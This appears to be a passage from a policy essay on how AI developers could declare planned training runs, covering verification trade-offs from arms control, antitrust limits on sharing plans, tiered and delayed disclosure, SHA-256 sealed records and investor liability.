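Companies that want to slow down together each need to know that the others are keeping to the plan. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its competitor's.

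In one version, a firm sees its competitor's progress only after a delay, when the competitor deploys its model. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the delay, so a longer delay makes cheating more attractive. Take these invented values:

- each unit of a firm's own progress raises the logarithm of its profit by 1, and each unit of its competitor's lowers it by 0.5
- safety advances half as fast as a firm at full speed
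- firms discount future profits at 60% a year

The model then gives the longest delay at which both firms will keep to the safe pace:

| Rate of disaster per year once AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | None is short enough |
| 0.3 (about a 26% chance within a year) | 7 months |
| 0.4 (about 33%) | 27 months |
| 0.5 or more (at least 39%) | Any delay |

At a rate of 0.3, joint restraint would be unsustainable if a firm kept its models internal for nine months before release. Restraint could last if an embedded evaluator reported the firm's progress within a month, a use of evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh themselves suggest.

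Their model covers progress that has already happened, whereas a declaration covers planned progress. If a developer truthfully declared a 90-day run 30 days in advance, a competitor would learn about the AI model roughly four months before training ended. A false declaration would not shorten the competitor's delay in finding out. Openness towards competitors therefore makes most sense when they have agreed to hold back and somebody checks their reports. Without an agreement, telling them exact plans in a close race could make matters worse.

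### Enough to verify, too much for security

Checking a declaration may reveal more than the declaration did. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side could exploit it. If no level of monitoring does both, the two sides can't reach a deal.

In their model, a state under an arms limit can secretly try to build a weapon. It will keep to the deal if:

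(chance of success + chance of being caught first) × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from the weapon − cost of trying

Suppose a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period and costs $1 billion. The deal creates $20 billion of value that the other side can use as a reward for compliance, and the weapon would be worth $60 billion. If success would be noticed and monitors catch a share τ of unsuccessful attempts, the condition is:

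(0.1 + 0.9τ) × 20 ≥ 0.1 × 60 − 1

τ ≥ 17%

If the weapon were worth $120 billion, monitors would need to catch 50%. Now suppose that inspections thorough enough to catch more than 40% would expose so many military secrets that the other side would be tempted to attack. The first deal is possible if monitors catch between 17% and 40%, but the $120 billion deal isn't, because it requires 50%.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three very different settings. Iraq had ended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that protected him. He had reason to fear inspections because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces because they would reveal what one minister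 called the "bareness of the cupboard". Limits on large warships avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could watch the shipyards.

The third setting is the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections of its own factories. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors instead watched a single production facility with a sensor that detected whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

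For AI, the trade-off could be severe. A training cluster may hold model weights, trade secrets and customers' data, and a government may use the same building for military work. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. Once rivals trusted it, hardware that reports only whether a run follows the rules would serve the same purpose as the missile sensor.

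A neutral monitor could also help by inspecting everything and reporting only whether each side complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may suspect the monitor of bias or of harbouring its enemy's spies. Iraq's experience shows that the fear of spies can be justified.

The declaration alone could help thieves time the theft of a model's weights if it reveals when training ends, because that is when the weights are most valuable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, which gives some idea of how much there is to attack.

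Belfield replies that very large clusters are hard to hide anyway. That is a fair point about the building, but an attacker can't learn from a satellite image which model is inside or which security measures protect it. Belfield proposes that companies tell the public only whether their security meets their own commitments, and give the details to their home government.

### Plans that competitors mustn't exchange

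Companies can break competition law by telling one another their plans. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, but courts examine it more closely when a few companies dominate a market and privately share detailed figures about the future. An exchange can also be evidence of a secret agreement to raise prices or limit output.

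Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" (informal coordination) that restrict competition. The European Commission can treat an exchange of intended prices or future production capacity between competitors as illegal without proving that it harmed customers. A single meeting can be enough, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Three developers who met to compare the dates and sizes of their next training runs would take a serious legal risk, even if they wanted only to make AI safer.

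Belfield proposes that companies publish the information or send it to a government, instead of sharing it privately with selected competitors. He thinks neither publication nor reporting to a government should raise competition concerns. Where companies need to exchange details about security, he would have them share only what is necessary, through a third party or a government process.

This is persuasive for a compulsory notice to a government, because a company that files one hasn't agreed anything with its competitors. Publication is less safe than Belfield suggests. Container shipping lines used to announce intended price rises on their websites and in the press. The European Commission was concerned that this helped them to coordinate, and in 2016 it accepted their promises to change the practice without finding that they had broken the law. A developer that announced "we will postpone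 our run if others do" might attract similar attention from regulators. The officials or trustee holding the declarations must also avoid passing one company's plans to another, or they would enable the exchange between competitors that the law forbids.

### Telling less, or telling it later

Tiered disclosure gives each recipient only the detail it needs. The invented company with 100,000 chips could divide its declaration like this:

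| Entry | Public, before the run | Home government, before the run | Public, six months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Second quarter of 2027 | 14 April to 12 July | Exact dates |
| Compute | Above 10^26 operations | 3.1 × 10^26 operations | Exact figure |
| Site | Country | Address, owner and number of chips | Country |
| Security | Whether it meets the company's own standard | RAND level and protective measures | Whether it met the standard |
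| Expected capability | Whether the model may reach a risk threshold | Forecast scores | Forecasts beside results |
| Evaluators | Names and weeks promised | Contracts and access | Weeks they received |

Schools, retraining programmes and evaluators could use the first column to prepare. A competitor would learn that a large run was coming, but not exactly when or how large. Dividing a declaration could also let a company deceive by giving the public and the government conflicting accounts, so the government should check that the public version accurately summarises the full one.

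Six months is a reasonable delay for publishing commercial details, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes from models younger than that. A delay does much less to protect a site, because a company may use the same cluster for years. It also postpones public scrutiny until after people have begun using the model, so it can't replace early notice to officials.

A government could instead publish totals for the whole industry. If five developers planned a combined 15 × 10^26 operations, the public would learn the general pace without seeing any one company's plan. But each company could subtract its own figure to find the total for the others. With only two companies, each would learn the other's plan exactly.

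American guidance for health-care companies, which regulators withdrew in 2023, treated some surveys of prices and wages as safe from most antitrust challenges. An outside party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%. Aggregating declarations within these limits would be hard in frontier AI, where one developer could easily account for more than a quarter of the total.

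### A sealed record

A company can also fix its declaration on a certain date without showing it to anyone. It calculates a hash of the text, the same kind of fingerprint that the proposed network taps would make of a data centre's traffic. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any text into a code of 64 characters. Changing one letter changes the whole code:

| Text | First 16 characters of the code |
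|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code, or to work backwards from a code to a text that can't be guessed. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company writes its declaration and adds a long random string.
2. It calculates the code and publishes it, or lodges it with a trustee who records the date.
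3. After the run, it reveals the declaration and the random string.
4. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match.

The random string is necessary because declarations are predictable. With 365 possible start dates, 180 compute figures and 20 sites, there are only about 1.3 million combinations. Without the string, a competitor with a laptop could try them all in seconds and see which one produced the published code.

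A match proves that the text existed by the recorded date and has not changed since. If Anthropic had sealed its planned November start date, opening the record later would have shown which day it had originally declared, but not whether it really meant to start then, because a company can seal a false date.

A match between a sealed record and a later run also doesn't prove that the company declared everything. A company could seal ten different plans and open only the one that came true. A trustee could prevent this by accepting only one record per company each quarter and requiring the company to open every record by a fixed date. Companies with no plans would also file, so that the existence of a record wouldn't reveal whether a company planned a run. A company could also seal one run and carry out two, which only inspections, whistleblowers or intelligence could reveal. Sealed records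 also give no advance warning, because others can't read the plans in time to prepare.

### What investors can sue over

Developers that sell shares to the public have a further reason not to lie, because investors can sue them over false statements that affect the value of their shares. However, American law gives special protection to statements about the future. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News.

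The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 covers "forward-looking" statements, including management's plans for products and operations. A company has a defence against private lawsuits over such a statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could change, or if the investors can't prove that it knew the statement was false. The defence doesn't cover statements about the present or past, and it doesn't stop the government's securities regulator from suing.

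Suppose a publicly traded developer writes, "We plan to begin a large training run in March, but security problems or chip shortages could delay it." If the run starts in June because the chips came late, investors who sued over the delay would probably lose. They would have a better case if the company had written "our cluster is ready" when it wasn't.

The act excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. A company is liable for a materially false statement in its registration document even if it didn't mean to deceive. If such a statement had inflated Anthropic's share price by 5%, investors who bought $81.3 billion of shares could have lost about $4 billion. California's maximum penalty is far smaller, at $1 million per violation. Courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, and an honest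 plan doesn't become false because the company later changes it.

The act wouldn't protect statements about future training in Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, because the prospectus was part of the company's offering. Amodei's essay appeared 11 days after the listing, so the act may protect his statement that pretraining would start in January at the earliest. A court might first have to decide whether the essay was still connected with the offering.

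The prospectus reportedly disclosed details about the delay, computing contracts and frequent releases. These matter to someone valuing the business, but they are a poor substitute for a declaration. A delay of more than a month commits the company to very little, and outsiders can't tell from a promise of frequent models how large any run will be.

Investors may also push a company to move too fast. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's computing agreements over the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion, and argues that this capital is a bet on speed. Shareholders might welcome the declaration of a huge run and punish the company for declaring a delay, even if both declarations were true.

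Securities law compensates only people who lost money. An investor who overpaid because a company exaggerated its next run could sue, but one who profited from a secret run would have nothing to claim. Liability to investors therefore gives outsiders some reason to believe a company that announces a large run, but much less reason to believe one that says it has no other runs planned.
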